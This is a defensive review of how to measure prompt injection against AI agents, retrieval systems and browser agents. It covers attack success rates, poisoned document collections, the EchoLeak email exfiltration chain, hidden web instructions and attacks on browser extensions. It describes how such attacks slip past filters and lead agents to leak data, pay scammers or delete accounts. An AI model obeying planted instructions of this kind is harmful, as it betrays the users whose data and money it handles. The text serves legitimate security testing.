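| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
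| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon was by far the most robust, but its attack success rate more than doubled when the attacker had a little over twice as many tries. These figures don't suggest that 320 tries is a natural place to stop.

The choice of attacker mattered just as much. When Kurakin and colleagues used any of three weaker Gemini models as the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios at 150 tries, so those tests alone would have given an attack success rate of 0%. A team that automates its red teaming should therefore name the attacking model and repeat the test when a stronger one becomes available, even if the assistant hasn't changed.

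Letting the attacker reuse what it learned also had a large effect. In one comparison, Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash without strategies prepared in advance. It broke 65% of the scenarios within 150 tries when it had to start each one afresh, and 95% when it could save what had worked and use it in later scenarios. Real attackers learn from their successes too. But when the attacker can do this in a test, a scenario's result can depend on which ones came before it, so testers need to report whether the attacker could reuse what it learned.

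In most benchmarks, the attacker tries to make the agent do something clearly harmful, such as stealing a password. Kurakin and colleagues instead used random, mostly harmless actions unrelated to the user's request. A model may refuse to steal a password because it recognises theft, yet still obey a stranger's instruction that looks innocent. A team could test the inbox assistant with one email requesting the calendar and another requesting a harmless reminder. If the assistant refuses the first and obeys the second, it is relying on its ability to recognise harm, and an attacker might get past it with a series of innocent-looking steps.

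These rates do not describe finished products, because the researchers switched off the defences that surround Gemini models and the attacker received more feedback than a stranger with an email account would. But they also scored attacks strictly, counting a success only when the target called exactly the right tool with almost exactly the right details, so some near misses that would worry a user counted as failures.

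Developers' own reports are harder to use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model did at least as well as Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the document, without the extra safeguards used in production. It also identifies one way in which the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, describes an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5. Comparisons like these help a customer choose between two versions of Claude, but the customer can't learn from them alone how often a planted email would work, or after how many tries.

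The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Gray Swan tested the model with Shade, its automated attacker, on 85 recorded sessions from coding and personal agents. Gray Swan restarted each session at the point where hostile content could enter, and counted a success if the model achieved the attacker's goal in its next turn. The report sets a good example by stating a clear rule for entry points, which is that any malicious outsider could reasonably reach them. This rule allows attacks through the inbox but would exclude attacks through the assistant's standing instructions.

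The report also warns against comparing models on this test, because Shade trained against Claude. An attacker trained against one company's models may do worse against another's, which would make the other company's model look safer than it is. Replaying a session recorded with a different model can also produce odd behaviour unrelated to the attack.

### Why the rates can't be compared

Even in one competition, a model can have several valid success rates, depending on what is counted. Contestants succeeded in 0.5% of their attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, but they succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). The set of attacks that had already worked somewhere had a 2.5% success rate against it.

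The problem is worse between studies, because several conditions usually change at once. Kurakin and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash in two tests. The attacker succeeded about 89% of the time on the team's own scenarios, with the surrounding defences off and up to 150 tries. It succeeded in six of 80 AgentDojo scenarios (7.5%), with the defences on and 25 tries. The attacker's goals also differed, so nobody can tell from these two results how much any one difference mattered.

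The table shows what counted as one case in the main studies. "Tries" means attempts to hijack the agent. The percentages don't form a ranking.

| Study | What the percentage counts | Tries allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, held-out tasks | Test cases | 1 | 81% |
| CAISI, five attacker tasks | Test cases, averaged over the tasks | 1 or 25 | 57% or 80% |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | User sessions | Several possible in a session | 12.7% on average |
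| Dziemian and colleagues | Attempts, including those that contestants never submitted for judging | 1 | 0.5% to 8.5% by model |
| He and colleagues | Pairs of tasks, using the best of three attacks | 1 to 250, depending on the attack | 12.5% to 47.5% by training |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Scenarios | 150 or 320 | 13% or 34% for Gemini 4 Argon |

Dziemian and colleagues report an overall success rate of 3.2%, measured against all attempts. Contestants could try an attack, read the response and then decide whether to submit it for judgement. They did so in 67,634 cases, and the success rate would be 12.8% if only those submissions were counted.

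A test can be harder on some models than on others, so rankings aren't necessarily more reliable than percentages. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models for Cisco and found that the order of the models changed depending on whether an attacker had one turn or several. Their tests weren't specific to agents, but Shade's training concentrated on Claude, which shows that an agent test can favour some models too.

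A fair comparison between two inbox assistants would give both the same mailbox, user requests, attacker and number of tries. To learn why one does better, testers would change one condition at a time, such as the model or the permission check. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) uses the name "isolated-variable method" for an approach drawn from a study of 14 models. Changing one condition at a time takes more runs than a single overall test, but a company that changes the model and the permission check together won't know which change to keep.

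## What does testing a retrieval system require?

An agent tested with AgentDojo is certain to encounter the attacker's text, but a retrieval system might never retrieve a stranger's hostile email, or might retrieve it every week. A tester has to measure both how often the system retrieves the hostile document and what the model does with it, because the two problems have different remedies.

### What to record at each stage

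In *Rag 'n Roll*, De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino (2024) examined three popular software frameworks for building retrieval systems and worked out their common design. Such systems collect documents, split them into passages, index the passages and select which ones to give the model. Some also reorder the selected passages before the model gets them.

A test should start by establishing who can add documents. Anyone who knows the address can add to a mailbox, while a company handbook may have three editors. The tester should submit the hostile document by the route the assumed attacker would use, then confirm that it arrived, since a spam filter may have stopped it. Writing the document straight into the system's document store would assume a much worse breach. Dehghantanha lists the store of private documents and its indexing software among the components whose compromise undermines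 the whole system's security.

Indexing can change a document before it reaches a model. In the default set-up that De Stefano and colleagues tested, passages were at most 1,000 characters long, so a long email was split into several passages and a hostile sentence could be separated from the text around it. Some systems also remove hidden text. The tester should therefore check what the index contains. Before starting another round, a team should also confirm that the system no longer retrieves its old test documents. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, describe a study in which deleted entries remained in a common type of index until someone rebuilt it.

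For each question, the tester should log which passages the system selected, in what order, and whether any contained the correct answer. Sometimes the system selects nothing, and *RAGStress* (2026), a benchmark that damages document collections in controlled ways, tracks how often this happens. A model that receives no documents can still answer correctly from its training, and without the log that would look like resistance to the attack.

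The selected passages then enter the model's input. Some frameworks insert them all at once, while others have the model draft an answer from one passage and revise it with the next. The tester should save the exact text the model received. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing company AI systems, suggests a minimum record for each retrieval: the query, who or what made it, the permission decision and the reason for it, and the identity and version of each source. A team that repeats the test later needs the version to know whether the documents have changed.

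Finally, testers need to record the system's answer or action. De Stefano and colleagues sorted answers into four groups: correct, false in the way the attacker wanted, a mixture of the two, and inconclusive, meaning neither. They ran 119 questions against a collection of about 3,100 documents. In a clean run with no hostile documents, 74.8% of the answers were correct and the rest were inconclusive. With one plain false document added for each question, 42.9% were correct, 19.3% were the attacker's, 18.5% were mixed and 19.3% were inconclusive. The attack success rate was therefore 19% or 38%, depending on whether mixed answers count as successes. Without the clean run, a tester might blame the attacker for every wrong or missing answer.

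### Three failures that need separate tests

Reports on retrieval systems often merge three failures under a heading such as "RAG security".

| Failure | Example in the inbox | What the tester checks |
|---|---|---|
| False content | A stranger's email gives a false new address for a colleague, and the assistant later repeats it to the user | Whether the answer endorses the false claim |
| Planted instructions | A stranger's email tells the assistant to send out the calendar | Whether the assistant acts on the text |
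| Unauthorised disclosure | An employee asks about pay, and the assistant summarises a private email between two managers | Whether text from a forbidden document reaches the model's input or the answer |

False content and planted instructions both require someone to write a hostile document, but unauthorised disclosure can happen even when every document is genuine and the employee is asking in good faith.

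A defence against one failure may do little about another. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes a defence that reliably blocked planted instructions but had difficulty detecting altered facts. A company that tested it only with planted instructions would not have learned that a changed figure in a building regulation could get through.

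Permission controls would not stop the stranger's email, because the user is allowed to read it. According to *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026), systems commonly label each passage with the people who may see it and filter on those labels, while others keep separate indexes for separate groups or enforce permissions in software outside the database. The model may not stop the email either. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review, cites research in which models' safety checks loosened significantly when malicious text looked like reference material or search results.

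A test for unauthorised disclosure should include answers that several people will see. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that every intended recipient must have permission to see the sources behind an answer. If a manager asks the assistant a question in a group chat and the system checks only the manager's permissions, the answer could expose a private email to everyone else in the chat.

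Searching the answers for copied sentences can also miss a leak. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that blocked all verbatim copying of runs of 20 tokens. An attacker who could ask three questions, adjusting them along the way, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. The tester should plant a few invented facts in the forbidden documents and check whether the answers reveal them in any wording.

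### Why the hostile document has to compete

The easiest test is to paste the hostile document into the model's input and see what the model does. This doesn't check whether the system would ever have retrieved the document.

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, found that most earlier evaluations had skipped the retrieval step in some way. In some, the user asked about the latest email, which contained the malicious text. In others, the collection contained only one malicious text, or the user's question had to include special wording. When Chang and colleagues added ordinary malicious text to 11 standard document collections and asked natural questions, the systems never retrieved it.

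That result doesn't make retrieval a dependable defence, because the same researchers showed that a determined attacker can overcome the barrier. In one of their tests, a user asked an assistant built on GPT-4o to summarise emails on a common topic, and a single hostile message led the assistant to leak secret login keys in about 80% of trials. A retrieval rate of zero may only mean that the attacker made no effort, so a report should state how capable the assumed attacker was.

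Pasting is still a good way to study the model on its own. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tampered with documents after retrieval and measured how often the model adopted the false text across 1,911 generated answers. It also ran the model with no documents and with irrelevant ones to establish how much retrieval helped. A test like this estimates how much a hostile document can influence the model once the document reaches it, but not how often users would be harmed.

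### Measuring the three steps

Suppose a team plants the stranger's email and asks the inbox assistant 1,000 questions (an invented number) about the email's topic.

| Step | Rate at this step | Questions left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The system retrieves the email | 40% of relevant questions | 400 |
| The model follows the instructions in it | 25% of those | 100 |
| The result is harmful | 50% of those | 50 |

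The overall rate is 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.05, or 5%.

The 40% measures exposure. A defender can reduce it by limiting who may add documents, excluding outside mail from some searches or changing how the system selects passages. The 25% measures how often the model follows instructions in text it should treat only as information. A more resistant model or a better separation of trusted and untrusted text can reduce it. The 50% measures how well the rest of the system contains the damage: in half of the cases where the model followed the instructions, something such as an approval step prevented the harm.

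If the team had pasted the email into the input, it would have skipped the retrieval step and reported a harm rate of 12.5%. That is a fair estimate of the danger once the email has been retrieved, but it is two and a half times the 5% rate for relevant questions. The rate across all questions is lower still, about one in 2,000 if one question in a hundred concerns the email's subject.

Two systems can have the same overall rate and need different repairs. Another assistant might retrieve the email for only 5% of relevant questions but follow its instructions every time and cause harm every time. Its overall rate would also be 5%, but a better approval step would help it far more than further work on retrieval. Separate rates also show when a repair has only hidden a weakness. If the first company cut retrieval from 40% to 4%, its overall rate would fall to 0.5%, but the model would still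 follow the instructions in a retrieved email as often as before. Connecting the assistant to a new source of documents could bring the problem back.

Small tests give poor estimates of the later steps. With 20 relevant questions, the model would follow the email only twice on average, which is too few cases to judge the approval step. The team would also have about a 36% chance of seeing no harm at all. It could supplement the full test by pasting the email into the input many more times, as long as it reports those runs separately. These rates are for a single email and one try at each question, and repeated attempts would give the attacker more chances.

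For false content, the middle step to measure is whether the answer endorses the false claim. Testing for unauthorised disclosure instead requires counting how often a forbidden passage reaches the model's input and how often its contents reach someone without permission to see them.

### What research on poisoned collections has found

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) established the basic experiment. It used three public collections of about 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts, with 100 questions for each. The attacker chose a false answer to each question and added five texts to the collection to support it. The attacker couldn't read the collection or query the answering model. In the harder version of the test, the attacker also knew nothing about the retrieval software. With the PaLM 2 model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions.

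Those well-known rates are less alarming than the size of the collections makes them look, because the system retrieved only five texts per question and the attacker had added five for each. In the smallest collection, 96% of the texts that reached the model were the attacker's, so the model usually had nothing true to compare them with. The attacker also knew the questions in advance.

Zou and colleagues measured whether a text was retrieved separately from whether it changed the answer. One kind of text they tried for comparison was retrieved every time but changed only 3% of the answers, so measuring retrieval alone would have given that attack a 100% success rate.

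Later researchers questioned the assumption that attackers' texts can outnumber correct ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, called it often unrealistic and studied attackers who add a single text. A month later, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, added more correct texts to the collections. They ran 13 attacks, including the one from *PoisonedRAG*. The table shows the harder version of that attack. The retrieval score, F1, has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of retrieved texts that were hostile with the share of hostile texts that the system retrieved.

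| Collection | Study | Retrieval score | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Zou and colleagues, PaLM 2 | 0.96 | 97% |
| Natural Questions | Zhang and colleagues' benchmark | 0.96 | 62% |
| Natural Questions with more correct texts | Zhang and colleagues' benchmark | 0.48 | 11% |
| HotpotQA | Zhang and colleagues' benchmark | 1.00 | 81% |
| HotpotQA with more correct texts | Zhang and colleagues' benchmark | 0.50 | 20% |

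The first two rows have the same retrieval score, so the gap between 97% and 62% must come from something else, such as the answering model, the choice of questions or the scoring. In the expanded collections, retrieval fell by half and success fell by at least three-quarters. The hostile texts that were still retrieved therefore seem to have had less influence when correct texts were also present. De Stefano and colleagues also found that repeating correct information in a collection made attacks less effective.

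Having plenty of good documents may not be enough to protect a company. In the benchmark, one of the attacks from *Practical Poisoning Attacks* still changed half of the answers in the expanded Natural Questions collection. Many company facts, such as a refund policy or a supplier's bank details, also appear in only one or two documents. A tester should include some of these facts, since a test built on well-documented facts will probably understate the risk.

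An attack can also succeed with a single document. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) used one false document per question against four models and three datasets, and succeeded 61% to 91% of the time. They tested on samples of the collections, which may contain fewer competing texts than the full collections, so these rates may not carry over.

Researchers have done less of this step-by-step measurement for instructions planted in documents. In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) built a benchmark of 6,200 pages styled like social media and ran the whole process, from collecting pages to generating answers. Each hostile page has a harmless counterpart, which helps separate the effect of retrieving a page from the effect of its instructions. The models followed planted instructions in 24.9% of queries without defences and 4.7% with all defences on. The benchmark reports changes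 in ranking separately. Guo and Wei checked their automatic scoring against human judgements, but they give the sample as 1,200 answers and then break down 1,400, so the large drop is more reliable than the exact percentages.

The way a test is scored can reverse its conclusion about a defence. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) ran each question four times, once for each combination of a clean or poisoned collection and the defence off or on. They also saved the retrieved passages and reran some questions with the hostile passages removed. If the false answer disappears, those passages caused it.

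In one test, researchers planted one false passage for each of 100 questions and tried a defence called TrustRAG, which filters passages and resolves conflicts between them. A language model judged that 35 responses endorsed the false answer without the defence and 11 with it. The model was unsure about nine or ten responses in each set, too few to explain the whole difference. Counting the responses that contained the false answer did not show this improvement. The total was 60 both with and without the defence, because many of the defended responses mentioned the false answer only to reject it.

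A simpler defence, telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence, made the results worse. As scored by the same judge, endorsements rose from 35 to 61 on those questions and from 42 to 55 on a second set. Even instructions that sound sensible therefore need testing like any other defence.

Refusals can distort test results by lowering the attack success rate, which is zero for a system that declines every question. Test reports should therefore give the refusal rate alongside the attack success rate. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* found that none of the papers it reviewed reported how often the defended system refused to answer.

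### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal data with one email from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files, internal sites and chat history. They named the attack EchoLeak. According to their report, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), an outsider could obtain anything in the model's input at the time, including the conversation so far and any company documents that Copilot had retrieved.

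The attacker sent an ordinary-looking email with instructions in it. Later, the employee asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. The model followed the instructions and put confidential data into a web address in its answer. The software that displayed the answer contacted that address automatically, which delivered the data to the attacker.

News reports called this a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The employee did, however, have to ask Copilot something that led it to retrieve the email. Ravia treats retrieval as a separate problem for the attacker and reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but gives no rate. The case therefore shows that all three steps can succeed in a real product, but not how often they would.

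Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that the company tried a first fix in April and found further problems in May. The flaw was made public on June 11, when INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, listed it as critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that no customers were affected, and Aim knew of none. Aim has a reason to stress the danger because it sells protection against such attacks, but Microsoft confirmed the flaw.

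*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces how an attack sent by email got past a filter meant to catch prompt injections, another that removed outside links from answers, and a rule about which sites the display software could contact. All three defenses were outside the model, as was the automatic request that carried the data away. A test of the model alone could have revealed that it obeyed instructions in an email, but would have missed most of the rest of the attack.

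Copilot would probably have passed a permission test too, because it retrieved only material the employee was allowed to see. The record of tool calls, which exposes a hijacked inbox assistant, might also have shown nothing unusual, because Copilot didn't send an email or run a program for the attacker. The leak happened when the employee's software displayed Copilot's answer. To catch this, a tester has to use the finished product as an employee would and watch what it sends over the network.

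Such a test takes time. Aim's co-founder told Goldman that his team spent about three months working out how Copilot operated. Microsoft's experience in April and May is also a reason to repeat the whole test after a repair, not just the step the repair was meant to block. In June 2026, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) announced another flaw that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information from Copilot over a network. The description also fits EchoLeak, but it is too general to show that the two flaws worked in the same way.

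## What is known about prompt injection through web content?

If the inbox assistant can also open web pages, the stranger no longer has to send an email, because instructions on any page the assistant reads might reach the model.

Attackers can plant instructions on web pages they don't own, including pages on reputable sites. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and worked out who had planted each instruction they found. Site operators had planted 81%, people who had posted material such as job listings on someone else's site had planted 18%, and 2% came from users' comments.

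People often can't see the injected instructions. About 70% of the instructions in the full study were in places that a browser never displays, such as comments in the page's code or HTTP headers, which a server sends along with the page. When the researchers loaded the pages that had instructions in ordinary page elements, only 5% of those instructions were visible.

Pages also change between visits. About a third of the instructions in ordinary page elements in the October 2025 archived copies had gone by January 2026. A site can also show one version to AI agents and another to everyone else, which an archive would not capture.

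### What researchers have found on live sites

Several teams searched for planted instructions in 2026. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published its findings in March. Google published a study in April, and the security company Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* the same month. The security companies Zscaler and Proofpoint followed in July, Zscaler with *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* and Proofpoint with *Notes from Underground*, which is about criminal tools.

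| Source | How the researchers found the material | What they counted | Evidence that an agent obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | Palo Alto's monitoring data | 12 example cases and 22 techniques, but no total number of pages | None |
| Khodayari and colleagues | Search for 3,963 phrases in 1.2 billion archived pages and two databases of internet servers, then manual checks | 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages | 81 of 5,200 runs in their own tests |
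| Google | Search of Common Crawl for known phrases, then sorting by Gemini and by people | Types of instruction, but no totals | None |
| Sewani | Forcepoint's monitoring data, searched for four phrases | 10 pages | None |
| Zscaler | Analysis of fraudulent websites | Two campaigns | Four of 26 models paid in its own test |
| Proofpoint | Closed criminal forums | Four kinds of tool, but no number of sellers or buyers | None |

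None of these researchers report a case in which a real user's agent followed instructions injected into a web page. Such cases may still have occurred, because a page shows only what its author wanted an agent to do. The evidence of what the agent did is in its logs, which its user or developer holds.

The pages are also rare. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion archived pages, or about one in 124,000. This is a minimum, since they searched only for known phrases and the archive leaves out most material behind a login. Thousands of the instructions were meant to make an AI system produce gibberish, stop it from reusing content or expose it as a bot, while only 13 were meant to extract secrets.

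Unit 42 reports a more alarming mix of cases, 14.2% of which aimed to destroy data. It doesn't give a total, so the number of pages involved is unknown. Its most elaborate example was a page advertising military glasses, which contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the ad. Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed success against an ad-checking system in use.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as an attack. One page that Sewani lists contained instructions for AI systems to refuse questions about its content and write a poem about corn instead. He classifies this as denial of service, but Google might well have classified it as a prank or an attempt to deter AI agents. Sewani writes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but he gives no example of an agent taking one. Google found little sophistication and few malicious instructions, although the malicious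 category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the underlying counts, so they could be small, such as a rise from 25 to 33.

These attacks may seem crude partly because of the search method. A search for "ignore previous instructions" would probably miss a request disguised as a normal step in the user's task.

Adding up the reports would also count some pages twice. Unit 42 and Zscaler both list a site designed to make agents buy running shoes, and Unit 42 and Sewani both list one that contains a request for agents to send $5,000.

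### Did any agents pay?

The better documented of the two campaigns Zscaler reported used a fake documentation page for a piece of software. In hidden text, the attacker told AI agents that they needed a $3 licence to fix an error, which they could pay for by card or cryptocurrency. The attacker also filled the page with search terms so that an agent looking for help with the software would be likely to find it.

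To test the page, Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, put it in an isolated environment with no real money, and set no spending limit. It ran the agent with 26 models, and four of them paid: two versions of Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler calls this "measurable real-world impact", but the only agent known to have paid was its own. It also doesn't say how many times it ran each model, so the 22 that didn't pay may still be vulnerable.

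The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but SC Media reports that none of the payments matched the small amount requested on the page. Even a matching payment wouldn't have shown that an AI agent had paid, because the page showed the same payment options to human developers.

The OECD database entry *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) nevertheless states that the attacks caused agents to make unauthorised payments and resulted in financial losses. The summary is labelled as AI-generated, with a notice that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views. Anyone counting incidents from databases should check the original report first.

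The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text described the fake site as the official one. None of the 26 models accepted the fake site when the test agent could compare it with the real one. GPT-5.4 accepted it when it read the page alongside other sources that did not include the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it read the page alone. A tester who tried only one of these conditions would have missed at least one failure.

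### Tools for sale

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents. The article draws on Proofpoint's July research, so it isn't separate evidence.

Proofpoint's researchers saw advertisements on closed forums for programs that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. Proofpoint describes the techniques as "still experimental" and names no victims. It doubts whether an agent would process the text in one of the sample PDFs. Its researchers think most criminals have had little reason to adopt these techniques because deceiving people still works well.

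The calendar tool is the most relevant to the inbox assistant. An invitation can appear in the user's calendar before the user accepts it, and the assistant may then read it while summarising the day. The researchers also found plans to put instructions in online advertisements, which would let an attacker place text on pages that someone else runs. Testers should therefore include invitations and advertisements as possible sources of hostile text.

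### Demonstrations against browsing products

In July 2026, the security company Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome start tasks that read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. According to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), Claude's extension waited for a click before starting one of nine built-in tasks but didn't check that the click came from a person. The attacker needs a malicious extension that can already run code on Claude's website (The Hacker News, 2026). By default, the user must approve the task, but they can turn this requirement off.

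In May, Anthropic had limited outside extensions to a fixed set of tasks after an earlier flaw. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* says that Anthropic acknowledged Manifold's reports the next day and then closed them as resolved. Manifold says the flaw was still there eight releases later. Constantin groups this case with three other July demonstrations as examples of one flaw, but the cause here is ordinary software that accepts a fake click as real, so a test that only planted text on web pages would not have found it.

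Hostile pages can also inject prompts without a malicious extension. The security company LayerX built a website with a puzzle game that rewarded wrong answers, then told the agent to copy sensitive information from a code repository. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover New BioShocking Attack That Tricks AI Browsers* reports that all six products tested were vulnerable, including ChatGPT Atlas, Comet and Claude's Chrome extension. LayerX reported the problem to the developers in October 2025, and only OpenAI fixed it.

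Atlas remained vulnerable after OpenAI's fix. In August 2026, according to SecurityWeek, researchers at the security company Zenity showed that a single comment on an X thread could hijack the agent, which could then act on other sites where the user was logged in. Callahan reports in *PleaseFix* that Zenity's work covered five browsing products and that some vendors declined to patch theirs.

The University of Washington paper *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* describes tests of seven products in January and February 2026. The same-origin policy is a browser rule that stops one website from reading another's data. An agent that can read both sites may carry data between them, so the protection is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Mugglehead reports that the university's team demonstrated an attack on Atlas and found similar weaknesses in Chrome with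 Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet. Products that gave their agents fewer permissions generally resisted attacks better.

As with EchoLeak, these demonstrations establish that an attack is possible, but not how often it would work or whether criminals have used it.

### A controlled test of web agents

A repeatable test needs websites that the tester controls. In *MUZZLE*, Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026) used a network of simulated sites that they could reset to the same state before each run. The sites included a code repository, a forum, a marketplace and a database tool. The attacker could post only what an ordinary user could post.

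The program, MUZZLE, first records the agent doing an ordinary task and notes which parts of each page it uses. It then plants an instruction in one of those parts, runs the task again and evaluates the result. If the attack fails, MUZZLE checks whether the agent read the instruction and ignored it or never read it, a distinction that a retrieval test also needs. It then revises the wording or the location. On the forum, for example, new posts were quickly pushed out of view and the agent never reached them, while replies to existing posts worked much better.

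The researchers tested an open-source web agent using GPT-4o on 11 combinations of user task and attacker goal, running each five times. The agent adopted the attacker's goal in 43 of the 55 runs and completed it in 18. It gave away the user's password in four of five runs, but never finished setting up a connection that would let the attacker monitor a code repository, which required filling in a long form. As with other near misses, a report should give both totals.

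Syros and colleagues found that GPT-4o often returned to the user's task partway through an attack, while GPT-4.1 tended to continue the attack. On the forum, GPT-4.1 deleted the user's account in four of five runs, compared with one of five for GPT-4o. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. Both models are well behind current ones, so the study's method is now more useful than its rates. The study's total of 44 attacks appears to count successful runs, including repeated successes at the same goal.

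### Real pages and planted pages

Khodayari and colleagues came closest to combining the two kinds of evidence. They took 100 of the instructions they had found on real pages and asked 13 models to summarise the pages, each in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%), whereas MUZZLE's attacks succeeded completely in 33% of runs. The models, tasks and scoring all differed, so the size of the gap means little. But one would expect a lower rate for instructions found on real pages if most people who plant them put in much less effort than a red team does.

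A team that tests only with copies of real pages will therefore probably underestimate a determined attacker, while a team that tests only with attacks built for its own agent may overestimate the threat the agent faces on an ordinary day. Planted pages also let the tester publish a harmless version of the same page and change one detail at a time, whereas a real page contains whatever its author wrote.

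The format of a page also affected the results. Models followed 3.9% of the planted instructions when they received plain text, 1.1% when they received the page's HTML code and 0.2% when they received the server's full response. Part of that apparent improvement came from errors, because the full responses were so long that 25.8% of those runs ended in one. In six runs, a model warned about the planted instruction and obeyed it anyway, so a warning alone shouldn't count as a successful defence.

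Most of the companies that found these pages or demonstrated these attacks sell security products, and Unit 42, Forcepoint and Zscaler all use their articles to promote their own. This is a reason to discount words such as "weaponized" and to look for the number of pages or test runs behind them, but not to doubt that the pages exist, because all three companies listed addresses that others could check. Their monitoring may also catch short-lived scam sites that a web archive misses. Google sells agents that browse the web, so it may have an incentive to understate the threat, but the academic study also found that data theft was rare. The University of Washington's results similarly give some independent support to the findings of the companies that attacked browsers.

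### What guidance should tell testers to do

Guidance should tell testers to host their own pages, because a live scam page may change or disappear during a test and could expose the agent to an unplanned attack. The tester can copy the layout of a real page and replace the payment details or harmful command with a harmless, easily detected action. The test pages should include a page that the attacker owns, a comment on a trustworthy page and an advertisement, because an attacker needs a different kind of access for each.

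Testers also need saved copies of the pages, including headers and scripts, so that they or another team can repeat the result. About half of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were in HTTP headers, which a screenshot or a copy of the page's text would miss and a browser's ordinary "save page" command may also leave out. Unit 42 found others that a script added after the page had loaded, sometimes with a delay. The log should therefore record how long the agent waited and exactly what text or images reached the model. If the agent can change the site, the tester must also reset it between runs.

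Scoring should allow for web pages whose instructions are harmless or even helpful to follow. Unit 42's article opens with a notice that AI agents should treat it as educational and not follow the commands it quotes. Google found site owners who asked AI systems to add useful context to their summaries. A test that fails an agent for acting on any such text would reward agents that ignore warnings, so scoring should depend on whether the agent did something the user wouldn't have wanted.

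Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. Developers should retest a web agent after any significant change, including a new model, tool, browser version or extension version, or a change in what the agent may do without approval. Retesting with the saved pages will show whether an old weakness has returned, but those pages don't change, so each retest also needs some new attacks.

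## What does a practitioner need to test such a system?

Each published guide covers part of a test of the inbox assistant, and the team has to combine the parts. The main source on keeping a test away from real systems is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), a set of ten voluntary practices. The table lists the preparations in the order a team would need them. "The alliance" is the Cloud Security Alliance.

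| Preparation | Where to find help | What the team must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Permission and scope | OWASP's primer, which passes on NIST's advice about scope | Agreement from each outside service |
| Map of tools, data sources, memory and permissions | The Japanese institute's questions about diagrams, sources and plug-ins; the architecture in OWASP's *Agentic AI* | A description of the attacker, since the alliance's agent guide leaves threat modelling to another framework |
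| Realistic copy | AgentDojo's simulated office | The mailbox, the user's request and the place for the hostile text, none of which the alliance's guide supplies |
| Containment | NIST, NSA and CISA | A version small enough for an office product |
| Records | OWASP's advice to trace each action to its input; the alliance's tests of logs | The exact text that reached the model |
| Scoring rule | OWASP's success and detection rates; the Japanese institute's advice to set criteria | A definition of one attempt, which OWASP and the alliance leave open |
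| Normal-task baseline | AgentDojo, which scores ordinary work too | A standard for its own product, since the alliance's four suggested metrics cover only attacks |
| Retesting | The Japanese institute's list of events; OWASP's suggested frequency | The number of runs each time |

Lists of risks, such as MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, help only with the map.

### Permission from everyone the test touches

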